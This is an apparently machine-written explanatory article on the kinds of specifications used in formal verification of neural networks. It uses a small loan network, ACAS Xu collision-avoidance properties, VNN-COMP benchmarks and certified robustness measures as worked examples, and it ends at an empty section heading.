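# Classes of specifications for neural network verification

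## What a specification asks of a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a trained network has a stated property. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves statements about programs and circuits. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof can cover every input in a set, even an infinite one. Someone must first write the property as a specification, a mathematical statement precise enough for an algorithm to check.

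For some programs, a specification can capture the whole task. As Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a short routine always terminates and produces the factorial of its input. He could do this because the factorial has a definition independent of the program. Recognising a cat has no such definition, so specifications for neural networks are mostly partial. Each states a condition that a good network would have to meet, without defining the whole task.

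### The network as a function

A feedforward network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights A, adds a list of constants b and applies a simple nonlinear "activation" function f. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) writes this as the map from x to f(Ax + b). Once training has fixed the weights, the network is a mathematical function, and one can prove things about it.

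The most important activation function for verification is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network whose only activation function is ReLU computes a continuous, piecewise linear function, and most verification methods assume such a network. In a classification network, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision.

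Consider a small loan-scoring network with three inputs: income i and debt d, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a group label g, which is 0 or 1. It has two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, i − d − 0.1g)

h2 = max(0, d − i + 0.1g)

The score for "approve" is h1 and the score for "refuse" is h2. The two expressions inside the brackets are negatives of each other, so at most one unit is positive, and h1 − h2 equals i − d − 0.1g. The decision is "approve" when this difference is positive and "refuse" when it is negative or zero. For example, an applicant with income 0.6, debt 0.3 and g = 0 gets scores of 0.3 and 0, so the loan is approved. The term 0.1g is a small penalty on members of group 1.

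This network is small enough to analyse by hand. Practical networks differ from it mainly in size. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the networks in this annual contest for verification software ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million.

### The verification question

A verification problem consists of a system S, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ, in the notation of *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018). Solving it produces either a proof that S, running in E, satisfies Φ or a counterexample. For the loan network, E is just the set of possible applications. E is far harder to write down for a self-driving car, because it includes the road, the other vehicles and how they respond to the car.

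A specification for a network on its own usually has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs that the property covers, and the postcondition Q is the condition that the output must meet. The network f satisfies the specification if Q(x, f(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P. A bank might require that every applicant with income i of at least 0.8 and debt d of at most 0.3 gets the loan. The least favourable case is i = 0.8, d = 0.3, g = 1, where the score difference is 0.4, so the property is true. If the bank relaxes the precondition to income of at least 0.5 and debt of at most 0.45, the property becomes false. The applicant with i = 0.5, d = 0.45 and g = 1 is a counterexample, with a score difference of −0.05.

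A verifier, the program that attempts such proofs, can answer true, false or unknown. The answer is often unknown because fast verifiers compute bounds on the network's values instead of the exact values. Take the claim that the two loan scores never add up to more than 1.5. It is true, since one score is always zero and the other never exceeds 1.1. But a verifier that bounds each unit separately finds that h1 is at most 1 and h2 at most 1.1, so it can only conclude that the sum is at most 2.1, which is too weak to prove the claim. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes this "don't know" state as a result of using bounds that safely enclose the true values but may enclose too much. One remedy is to split the problem. If i − d − 0.1g is positive, then h2 is zero and the sum is at most 1; if it is not, h1 is zero and the sum is at most 1.1. Together, the two cases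 prove the claim. On a big network, verifiers that work this way ("branch and bound") may need so many splits that they run out of time. In the experiments of *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), more than half of the inconclusive answers came from verifiers that had reached the limit of 900 seconds. Almost a third came within the first seconds, because many tools rejected the problem.

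A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines completeness slightly differently, as returning "true" for every true property, and points out that this is easy to achieve without soundness. A program that searches for a counterexample and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete in this sense, but it is of little use for guarantees. The contest's scoring also favors soundness. According to Ladner and colleagues, correctly verifying or refuting a property earns 10 points, an unknown earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

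Soundness is hard to check because nobody knows the right answers to difficult problems in advance. The previous year's contest therefore included a benchmark, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), in which every property is false and some counterexamples are hard for standard search methods to find. A verifier that certifies one of these properties probably has a bug.

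The program that runs can also differ from the function in the proof, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in standard double precision comes to 0 when the machine rounds down and works from left to right, and to 1 when it subtracts first. They built networks that behave well as real-number functions but misbehave when a particular order or precision of arithmetic triggers a hidden switch, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A proof of a specification therefore usually applies to the idealised function, and extending it to the deployed network takes a further argument about the hardware and software.

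### The taxonomy of 2018

By 2018 researchers had proposed many algorithms for verifying neural networks but had written very little about which properties those algorithms should verify. Seshia and colleagues at Berkeley addressed this with a survey that collected and sorted the properties assumed or stated in work on designing, attacking and verifying networks.

The survey begins with how people use networks, because the use determines which specifications make sense. In the first case, a network handles perception inside a larger loop. A car's emergency braking system feeds camera images to a network that detects objects, a controller acts on the detections, the car moves, and the camera takes new images. The network is one component, and the machine around it usually has requirements of its own. In end-to-end control, a single network goes all the way from sensor data to steering, as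 in an experimental car built at Nvidia. Other networks make open-loop decisions, where the output does not feed back into the next input. The survey's example is approving loans, where the network is the entire system. Finally, some networks learn to do the work of ordinary programs, such as sorting a list, and these can be specified completely. Bollig's formula for sorting requires the outputs to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the inputs.

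The main classification groups specifications by meaning. System-level specifications concern the whole system, such as a minimum distance between the car and any obstacle. Input-output relations are the preconditions and postconditions already described. Robustness means that small changes to the input change the output little or not at all, and semantic invariance means the same for meaningful and possibly large changes, such as moving an object within a picture. Monotonicity means that increasing a given input can move the output in only one direction. For example, a higher income should never turn a loan approval into a rejection. Fairness restricts the influence of sensitive attributes. Distributional assumptions describe the inputs the network will receive, coverage criteria define when a set of tests is thorough enough, and temporal specifications govern behaviour over a sequence of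 steps. Another category covers the learning algorithm instead of the trained network, and the survey cites work in this category that used interactive theorem proving to find errors in machine-learning software.

Seshia and colleagues note that these categories overlap. In the loan network, suppose the bank demands that changing g alone never changes the decision. That is a fairness requirement, because g is the sensitive attribute. It is also a case of semantic invariance, which the survey defines by dividing the inputs into classes and requiring the same output throughout each class. Here each class holds the two applications that share an income and a debt. The label matters less than the formula, since a verifier receives only the formula. Accordingly, Seshia (2021) treated purpose as one of four dimensions in a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*. The others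 were whether the property belongs to the system or to a component, whether it is Boolean (it holds or fails) or quantitative (like a total reward), and how many runs one must examine to find a violation, a dimension already present in the 2018 survey.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

This distinction comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as a set of traces, each recording one execution. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if all of its traces are in that set. For example, "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property because each execution can be checked on its own. Many security policies instead require comparing executions. One such policy is that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs, which no single execution can violate. The paper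 calls this kind of requirement a hyperproperty and defines it formally as a set of sets of traces, where each inner set represents a permitted system. Every trace property can be recast as a hyperproperty, but in the neural network literature, the word usually refers to properties that require a comparison.

For a feedforward network, a trace is an input together with its output. The bank's rule about high incomes and low debts is a trace property, and one refused applicant can show that the network violates it. The rule that g must not matter is a hyperproperty. With i = 0.5 and d = 0.45, the network approves the applicant from group 0, whose score difference is 0.05, and refuses the one from group 1, whose score difference is −0.05. Either decision would be acceptable alone, but together they violate the rule.

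Robustness around one given input is a trace property, because the network's decision at that input is known beforehand and each altered input can be checked against it separately. Robustness over all inputs has no fixed reference point, so checking it requires comparing the network's decisions on pairs of inputs, which makes it a hyperproperty.

Many specifications that compare runs do not need a new kind of verifier. Clarkson and Schneider start with safety properties, which forbid some "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can repair. They define k-safety, where the bad thing involves at most k traces, and prove that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. This construction is known as self-composition. With two copies of a network, a violating pair of runs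 becomes a single bad run of the doubled network. Global robustness, semantic invariance and monotonicity all have k = 2, and Seshia and colleagues conclude that "in theory" they are not much harder to verify than ordinary safety properties. In practice, doubling a large network can put a proof out of reach, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete and the running time of every known method can grow very quickly with network size. Two copies of the loan network are still trivial to verify, with six inputs and four hidden units in total.

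The reduction does not work for properties that depend on averages. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all executions of a system. A few slow responses do not establish a violation, because enough fast ones could bring the mean back down. Similarly, no pair of decisions can violate a requirement that the two groups of loan applicants have equal approval rates. Whether that requirement holds depends on how incomes and debts are distributed in the population.

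The table sorts the categories by the number of runs and the role of probability. It follows the 2018 survey, except that it splits fairness into two rows because a rule about pairs of applicants involves no probability.

| Class | Runs compared | Probability? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level specification | Usually one; more for some security policies | Usually not | A moving car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles |
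| Input-output relation | One | No | Income of at least 0.8 and debt of at most 0.3 lead to approval |
| Robustness around a given input | One | No | The applicant with i = 0.6, d = 0.3, g = 0 stays approved if income and debt each move by at most 0.1 |
| Robustness over all inputs | Two | No | Any two applicants with nearly equal incomes and debts, and the same g, get nearly equal scores |
| Average-case robustness | All | Yes | The expected error under the worst small change to each application stays low |
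| Semantic invariance | Two | No | Moving a car within an image does not change the answer "car" |
| Monotonicity | Two | No | Raising income alone never turns approval into refusal |
| Fairness between individuals | Two | No | Changing g alone never changes the decision |
| Fairness between groups | All | Yes | Approval is equally likely for g = 0 and g = 1 |
| Distributional assumption | All | Yes | New applicants follow the same distribution as those in the training data |
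| Coverage criterion | One, or a whole set of tests | Usually not | A test application makes h2 positive |
| Temporal specification | One, over many time steps | Usually not | Whenever a monitored value reaches a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it |

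## Conditions on inputs and outputs

The most direct way to specify a network f is to pair a precondition P with a postcondition Q:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

In the bank's rule, P is "income i is at least 0.8 and debt d is at most 0.3", and Q is "the score for approve is higher than the score for refuse". The rule holds because the score difference, i − d − 0.1g, is at least 0.4 wherever P is true.

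*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a tool that translates properties from one common language into the format of whichever verifier the user chooses. The paper uses a slightly narrower form in which the postcondition mentions only the outputs. This form can express the bank's rule, but not a rule that ties the output to the input, such as "the score difference must stay within 0.1 of i − d".

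### The counterexample query

Verifiers usually look for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. If none exists, the property is true. An applicant would violate the bank's rule if i ≥ 0.8, d ≤ 0.3 and h1 ≤ h2, where h1 and h2 are the scores for approve and refuse. (A tie counts as a violation because the network refuses when the scores are equal.) The condition h1 ≤ h2 requires i − d − 0.1g to be at most 0, but the conditions on income and debt make it at least 0.4, so no applicant can meet all three conditions.

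In this form, a verification problem is a list of constraints, and the verifier must decide whether they have a solution. It returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable) if they have none, which means that the property holds, and "sat" if they have one, which means that the property fails.

The annual verification contest uses a language called VNN-LIB for these queries. As Shriver and colleagues explain, it is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard language for constraint solvers, with the convention that names starting with X stand for network inputs and names starting with Y for outputs. In version 1.0, the core of the query for the bank's rule looks like this:

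```
; X_0 = income, X_1 = debt, X_2 = group
(assert (>= X_0 0.8))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 0.3))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 1.0))

; Y_0 = approve, Y_1 = refuse
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The last line is the opposite of what the bank wants. The query also lets the group label take any value between 0 and 1, although real applicants have only 0 or 1. A rule proved for this larger set also holds for real applicants, but the query can produce meaningless counterexamples, such as an applicant with a group label of 0.7. To avoid this, the query could list the two groups separately, since the language allows "or" as well as "and".

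Before VNN-LIB, most verifiers had their own formats, and some had no format for properties at all. Shriver and colleagues report that users of Neurify had to write code for each new property and recompile the verifier. VNN-LIB 1.0 solved only part of this problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 never had a formal grammar, so the developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also has no way to state whether the numbers in a query are real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses.

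A "sat" answer is easier to check than an "unsat" answer because anyone can run the network once on the counterexample. The contest therefore requires verifiers to supply the input. In 2026, a late bug in Agate, a new verifier, corrupted the inputs Agate reported, and Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it.

Checking a counterexample can give an ambiguous result when the input lies very close to the boundary. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. The organisers responded in 2026 by fixing the software that runs the check. The input must now satisfy the input condition P exactly, but a verifier still gets its points if the output misses the violation by no more than 0.0001.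 The organisers do not use such a result to penalise another verifier that claims a proof.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known specifications of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other traffic. When another aircraft is nearby, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. An early version looked up the scores of these advisories in a table of about two gigabytes, which was too large for the computers on many aircraft. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes.

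There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude (nine values). Each has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and takes five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the intruder, in feet
- the direction θ of the intruder, in radians from straight ahead
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
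- the aircraft's own speed v_own, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed v_int, in feet per second

The five outputs are the scores of the advisories. Unlike in the loan network, the lowest score wins.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published ten properties of these networks, together with Reluplex, one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks. The table lists four of the properties and their outcomes in the instance-by-instance results of Ladner and colleagues.

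| Property | Precondition | Postcondition | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1145; v_int ≤ 60 | Its score is at most 1500 | Holds for all 45 networks |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | As for property 1 | Its score is not the highest | Fails for 39 of 45 |
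| 3. If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | Its score is not the lowest | Holds for 42 of 45 |
| 7. If the aircraft are far from sharing an altitude, the advisory is never a strong turn | All inputs of one network | Neither strong turn has the lowest score | Fails |

The networks take rescaled inputs, and the unusual figure of 55,947.691 feet corresponds to a rescaled value of exactly 0.6. A query must use the rescaled values, so a conversion error would lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

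A query states the negation of a postcondition, so the postcondition determines how the query's constraints are joined. Property 3 fails if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, so its query needs four constraints joined by "and", one for each of the other advisories. Property 7 fails if either strong turn has the lowest score, so its query needs an "or".

The contest runs properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 instances. In 2017, solving times ranged from seconds to days, and Reluplex never finished some instances, including property 7. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per instance, and three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Most instances took them a few seconds, and one of the hardest took PyRAT about 25 seconds.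 Each found a counterexample to property 7 in less than two seconds. All three ran on graphics processors, so some of the improvement is due to hardware. Better software has also become easier to write. Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

The networks are tiny by current standards but not trivial to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a deliberately basic verifier, SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries to bound the outputs without splitting the problem into cases. It solved only 92 of the 186 instances.

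A counterexample proves that the network violates the rule, but the rule itself may be wrong. Property 3 fails for three networks, which apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not share an altitude for at least 60 seconds. In that situation, "clear of conflict" is a defensible answer even with an intruder straight ahead, and Katz and colleagues left these networks out of their original test. The failures of property 2 are harder to judge. If "clear of conflict" has the highest score, the network is advising a turn to avoid an intruder more than 17 kilometres away. But at 1145 feet per second, the aircraft would cover that distance in less than 50 seconds, so an early turn may be reasonable.

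Engineers could write such rules for collision avoidance for two reasons. First, every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so "straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into ranges of angles and speeds. Second, the networks replaced an existing table, so engineers could look up what the table recommended in a region and use that as an independent standard for the network's behaviour. However, the rules apply to one advisory at a time, while keeping two aircraft apart depends on a series of advisories over time.

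### Aircraft parts, power grids and databases

Several industrial benchmarks in the 2025 and 2026 contests use conditions of the same form. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings over time. Airlines could use these estimates to replace parts when needed instead of on a fixed schedule. The company's "if-then" properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings fall within given ranges. Wider ranges for the readings cover more situations, which makes the requirement stronger and harder to prove.

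The same benchmark includes robustness and monotonicity properties around individual readings. In 2026, seven verifiers solved all 62 instances, proving the property in 45 and finding counterexamples in 17. The company says its motive is certification, since aviation authorities want evidence that a component has no unintended functions, and tests alone cannot rule them out.

The power-flow benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, concerns the operation of an electricity grid. Grid operators repeatedly solve an optimisation problem to decide how much each generator should produce. A network can predict the solution quickly, but its prediction may break the physical and engineering limits that a proper solution respects. The benchmark covers four kinds of limit:

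- the power arriving at each point of the grid must equal the power leaving it
- the flow on each line must stay within the line's limits
- each generator's output must stay within its range
- each voltage must stay within its range

The precondition allows the demand for power to vary around a pattern for which a valid solution exists, and the postcondition caps the worst violation of a limit. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved 68 of the 69 instances, proving 62 and refuting six. These proofs are less informative about a real grid than they may appear, because the benchmark's designers chose the caps and the amount of variation partly by checking that a simple attack could not easily find a counterexample. An engineer would instead choose them based on what the equipment can tolerate. The designers also acknowledge that their variations in demand do not exactly follow physical laws.

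The clearest case is perhaps the "learned index", a network that predicts where a key is stored in a sorted database. Its specification is a list of paired input and output intervals, and any key in an input interval must produce a position in the matching output interval. The database contains every correct answer, so the specification can cover the whole task up to a permitted error, much as a table of advisories could in principle supply one condition per entry. The benchmark combines these properties with others for networks that estimate the size of query results or choose the quality of streamed video. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in 2026.

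### Conditions that are not linear in the outputs

Most verifiers expect the postcondition to be linear, meaning that it has the form cᵀy + d ≤ 0, where y is the list of outputs and c and d are fixed. For example, the requirement that approve exceed refuse by at least 0.4 is h2 − h1 + 0.4 ≤ 0. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), which uses this notation, extends verification to conditions of the form F(x, y) ≤ 0, where F can be a nonlinear function of both the input x and the output y.

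Their example from physics is a pendulum that loses energy to friction. Its state consists of a horizontal position w, a height h and an angular velocity ω. A network takes the current state and predicts the next one, (w′, h′, ω′). The energy of a pendulum of mass m and length l is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²

where g is now the acceleration due to gravity. Since a damped pendulum cannot gain energy, the prediction must satisfy E(w′, h′, ω′) ≤ E(w, h, ω) for every state. This condition is quadratic because it contains the square of the velocity. Suppose that mass and length are both 1 and the network predicts that the height stays the same while ω rises from 1 to 1.1. The kinetic energy goes from 0.5 to 0.605, so the prediction breaks the law, even though it may be close enough to the truth to score well on an ordinary accuracy test.

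The paper's other two examples concern the consequences of mistakes. In a self-driving car, confusing a dog with a cat matters less than confusing a tree with a car. Qin and colleagues assign a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels and require the expected distance between the true label i and the predicted one to stay below a limit ε:

Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ ε

P(j|x) is the probability the classifier assigns to label j. A 10% chance of a mistake at distance 1 contributes 0.1 to the sum, and the same chance of a mistake at distance 5 contributes 0.5. The condition is nonlinear because classifiers compute these probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total of the results. The last example is an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up. The limit here applies to the expected error in the digits' sum, so reading 3 and 5 as 4 and 4 causes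 no error.

One way to test such a condition is to search for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input to increase F. If F becomes positive, the condition is false. If it does not, the condition may still be false, because the search may have become stuck. To obtain a proof, Qin and colleagues solve an easier problem. They enclose all possible combinations of input, output and F in a convex set, a shape without dents or holes, and do the same for each activation function. For instance, if a velocity ω lies between 0 and 2, its square lies on or below the straight line 2ω. Standard optimisation methods can then find the largest value of F within the enclosure. If that value is zero or less, the condition holds. If it is positive, the result is inconclusive, because the maximum may lie in a part of the enclosure that the network can never reach. At ω = 1, for example, the line allows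 a value of 2, while the true square is 1.

### Building the formula into the network

Another option is to change the network instead of the verifier. The power-flow benchmark needs this because the flow of alternating current depends on sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 does not have. Its successor also lacks them, since it has only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The benchmark's network therefore includes a second component that computes how much the predicted solution violates each limit. The query then only has to compare the computed violation with a number.

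A similar trick handles rules that relate outputs to inputs. The rule mentioned earlier requires the loan network's scores to satisfy −0.1 ≤ (h1 − h2) − (i − d) ≤ 0.1. To check this, one can add connections that carry i and d unchanged to the end of the network, and then a layer that computes z = h1 − h2 − i + d. The query then involves only z, which equals −0.1g and so always lies between −0.1 and 0. The LinearizeNN benchmark uses this construction to check that a controller for taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler linear model of itself. Nine verifiers solved all 60 of its instances in 2026.

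Shriver and colleagues built a tool that automates a version of this approach. Suppose a network classifies pictures of clothes, and the user requires that whenever the answer is "coat", the score for "pullover" is at least the score for "sneaker". Some verifiers can only check that a network's decision stays the same. The tool adds layers that classify the original outputs as violations or non-violations, so these verifiers can check the user's rule by checking that the decision stays "non-violation". Together with other conversions, this raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

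Attaching a formula to a network means that the verifier analyses a different file from the one in use. Roy and colleagues raise this objection to merging several networks before verification, and it applies equally here. Part of the specification moves from a short, readable query into the network's layers, where mistakes are harder to notice. The verifier must also be able to bound every function in the formula. On the power-flow benchmark, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved more than 70% of the instances.

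### Gaps between rules and inputs without names

Even a long list of such conditions usually leaves most of a network's behaviour unspecified. A network that approves every loan satisfies the bank's rule. The bank could add a rule that applicants with low incomes and high debts must be refused, but it would still have no rule for the applicants in between. That rule is hard to write, because the bank trained the network to decide cases for which nobody had a formula. Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers intruders between 1500 and 1800 feet away, so proving it guarantees nothing about an intruder at 1400 feet. Adding properties narrows these gaps, but only a complete reference, such as the contents of a database, can close them.

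The form also depends on each input having a meaning of its own. Income, distance and sensor readings have names and units, so an expert can say which values matter. The largest image classifier in the contest takes 150,528 numbers, each the brightness of one colour at one point. No single number represents a pedestrian, and a slight movement of the camera changes which numbers the pedestrian affects. "If there is a pedestrian in the road, brake" has a clear postcondition, but nobody can write its precondition as a set of ranges for pixels. That would require a formula for recognising pedestrians, which is the task the network was trained to perform. It is possible, however, to specify a range around each pixel value in a particular photograph that a person has already labelled.

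## Robustness around a given input

A network is locally robust at a given input if it makes the same decision for every input within a set distance of that one. Researchers began studying this property because ordinary training often fails to produce it. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, which showed that imperceptible changes to an input can make a network fail. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples.

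### The smallest change and the bounded change

Let x be the given input, δ a change to it and μ(δ) the size of that change. Seshia and colleagues first write the property as an optimisation problem:

minimise μ(δ) subject to δ ∈ Δ and f(x + δ) ∈ T(x)

Δ is the set of permitted changes. T(x) is the set of outputs an attacker wants to cause, usually every class except the correct one. The solution is the smallest change that alters the decision, and the larger it is, the more robust the network is at x.

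The decision form fixes a bound ε in advance:

for all δ ∈ Δ: if μ(δ) ≤ ε, then f(x + δ) ∉ T(x)

This is a precondition with a postcondition, so a verifier can handle it like the bank's rule. For a classifier with ten classes, the query joins nine conditions with "or", each of which holds if a particular wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. Repeating the query with larger and smaller values of ε narrows down the solution of the optimisation problem.

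Published definitions differ on which decision the network must give near x. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) requires the correct label, so a network cannot be robust at an input it misclassifies. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) requires only the same decision that the network gives at x, even if that decision is wrong.

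Dreossi and colleagues cover many such variants with a definition that specifies which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from x, and what behaviour the attacker wants. A targeted attack must cause the altered input to receive one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and is therefore easier to carry out and harder to defend against.

### Three ways to measure distance

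Take an applicant to the loan network with income 0.6, debt 0.4 and g = 0. The score difference is 0.2, so the network approves. Suppose that income and debt may change but the group label may not. The decision becomes "refuse" once income minus debt has fallen by 0.2, and the size of that change depends on the measure of distance:

- **L1** adds up the absolute changes. The smallest change that alters the decision is 0.2, for example a drop of 0.2 in income alone.
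- **L2** is ordinary straight-line distance. The smallest change is about 0.14, with income falling by 0.1 and debt rising by 0.1.
- **L∞** counts only the largest single change. The smallest change is 0.1, with income and debt again moving by 0.1 each.

Verification mostly uses the L∞ norm, which limits the change to each number in the input separately. This gives one range per input variable, the simplest precondition to write in VNN-LIB. An L2 limit describes a ball, which linear constraints can only approximate.

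Most image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers usually write ε as a fraction of 255. At ε = 1/255, each number can increase by one, decrease by one or stay the same. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Even this small bound allows up to 3³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 1,466 digits, so testing them all is impossible.

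### Proving the property with intervals

The simplest proof method replaces each number by a range and computes with the ranges. For the applicant above and ε = 0.05, it works as follows:

1. Income lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and debt between 0.35 and 0.45.
2. Income minus debt is at least 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 and at most 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.
3. The approve score h1 therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.30. Debt minus income is always negative, so the refuse score h2 is 0.
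4. The score difference is at least 0.10, so the network approves every applicant in the range.

Kaulen and colleagues describe the general procedure, interval bound propagation, using the centre c and half-width r of each range. A layer with weights A and constants b turns c into Ac + b and r into |A|r, where |A| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. In the loan network, the range for i − d has centre 0.2 and half-width 2ε, so the score difference is at least 0.2 − 2ε. This proves robustness for every ε below 0.10.

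At ε = 0.15 the lower bound is −0.10, which is inconclusive without a counterexample. A quick way to look for one, which Dreossi and colleagues credit to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is to compute the direction in which each input most increases the error and move every input by ε in that direction. This lowers income and raises debt, giving the point (0.45, 0.55), where the score difference is −0.10. The network refuses the loan there, so the property is false. The smallest ε at which the property fails is 0.10, because the scores tie at (0.5, 0.5) and the network refuses ties.

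Intervals give the exact answer here, but in larger networks they become too wide because the method treats related units as independent, as in the earlier sum of the two loan scores. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN compute tighter bounds by expressing them as linear functions of earlier values in the network. If the bounds are still too weak, these verifiers split the problem into cases.

### Measures over many inputs

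Researchers learn little about a network from a property of one applicant, so they combine the results for many inputs. For example, the network approves four applicants from group 0, although one of them, A, should have been refused.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Right decision | Smallest L∞ change that alters the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | Refuse | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.40 | Approve | 0.10 |
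| C | 0.50 | 0.42 | Approve | 0.04 |
| D | 0.44 | 0.40 | Approve | 0.02 |

Seshia and colleagues list two measures by Osbert Bastani and colleagues. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs at which the network is not locally robust. For ε = 0.05 it is 50%, because inputs C and D fail. Adversarial severity is the average, over the inputs that fail, of the smallest change that alters the network's output. Here it is 0.03, and a lower value is worse.

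Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves that the network gives the correct label everywhere within distance ε. Of the four inputs, the network classifies B, C and D correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 75%. It is robust only at A and B, and it misclassifies A, so only B counts toward certified accuracy, which is 25%.

Aleksander Madry and colleagues use the expected worst-case loss:

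E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The average runs over inputs x with correct labels y, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong an output is. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the four applicants have worst-case losses of 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.75.

Madry and colleagues introduced this formula as a training objective, which the network's weights are chosen to minimize. Finding the exact worst-case change to the input is too slow, so they use repeated gradient steps to search for a change that raises the loss, though this may miss the worst one. Certified training instead minimizes a guaranteed upper bound on the loss, which the best current methods compute using intervals. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the resulting networks are easier to verify but usually much less accurate on unaltered images.

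The figures below, which Ladner and colleagues report for networks with certified training, show the drawback. Each row covers 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds of verification per image. TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
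| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

A bound of 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness range, yet barely a third of the CIFAR-10 images are certified at that bound. Simple images allow far larger bounds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Kaulen and colleagues certified 94% of the test images at ε = 0.3, which is 30% of the range.

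Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier, because a timeout counts as a failure. The first two rows therefore do not establish which network is more robust. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wider network would score 74.6% and the narrower one 72.6%.

Published figures also tend to be too high because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated part of their study with separate images for tuning, the results were worse.

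### How much of the competition is local robustness

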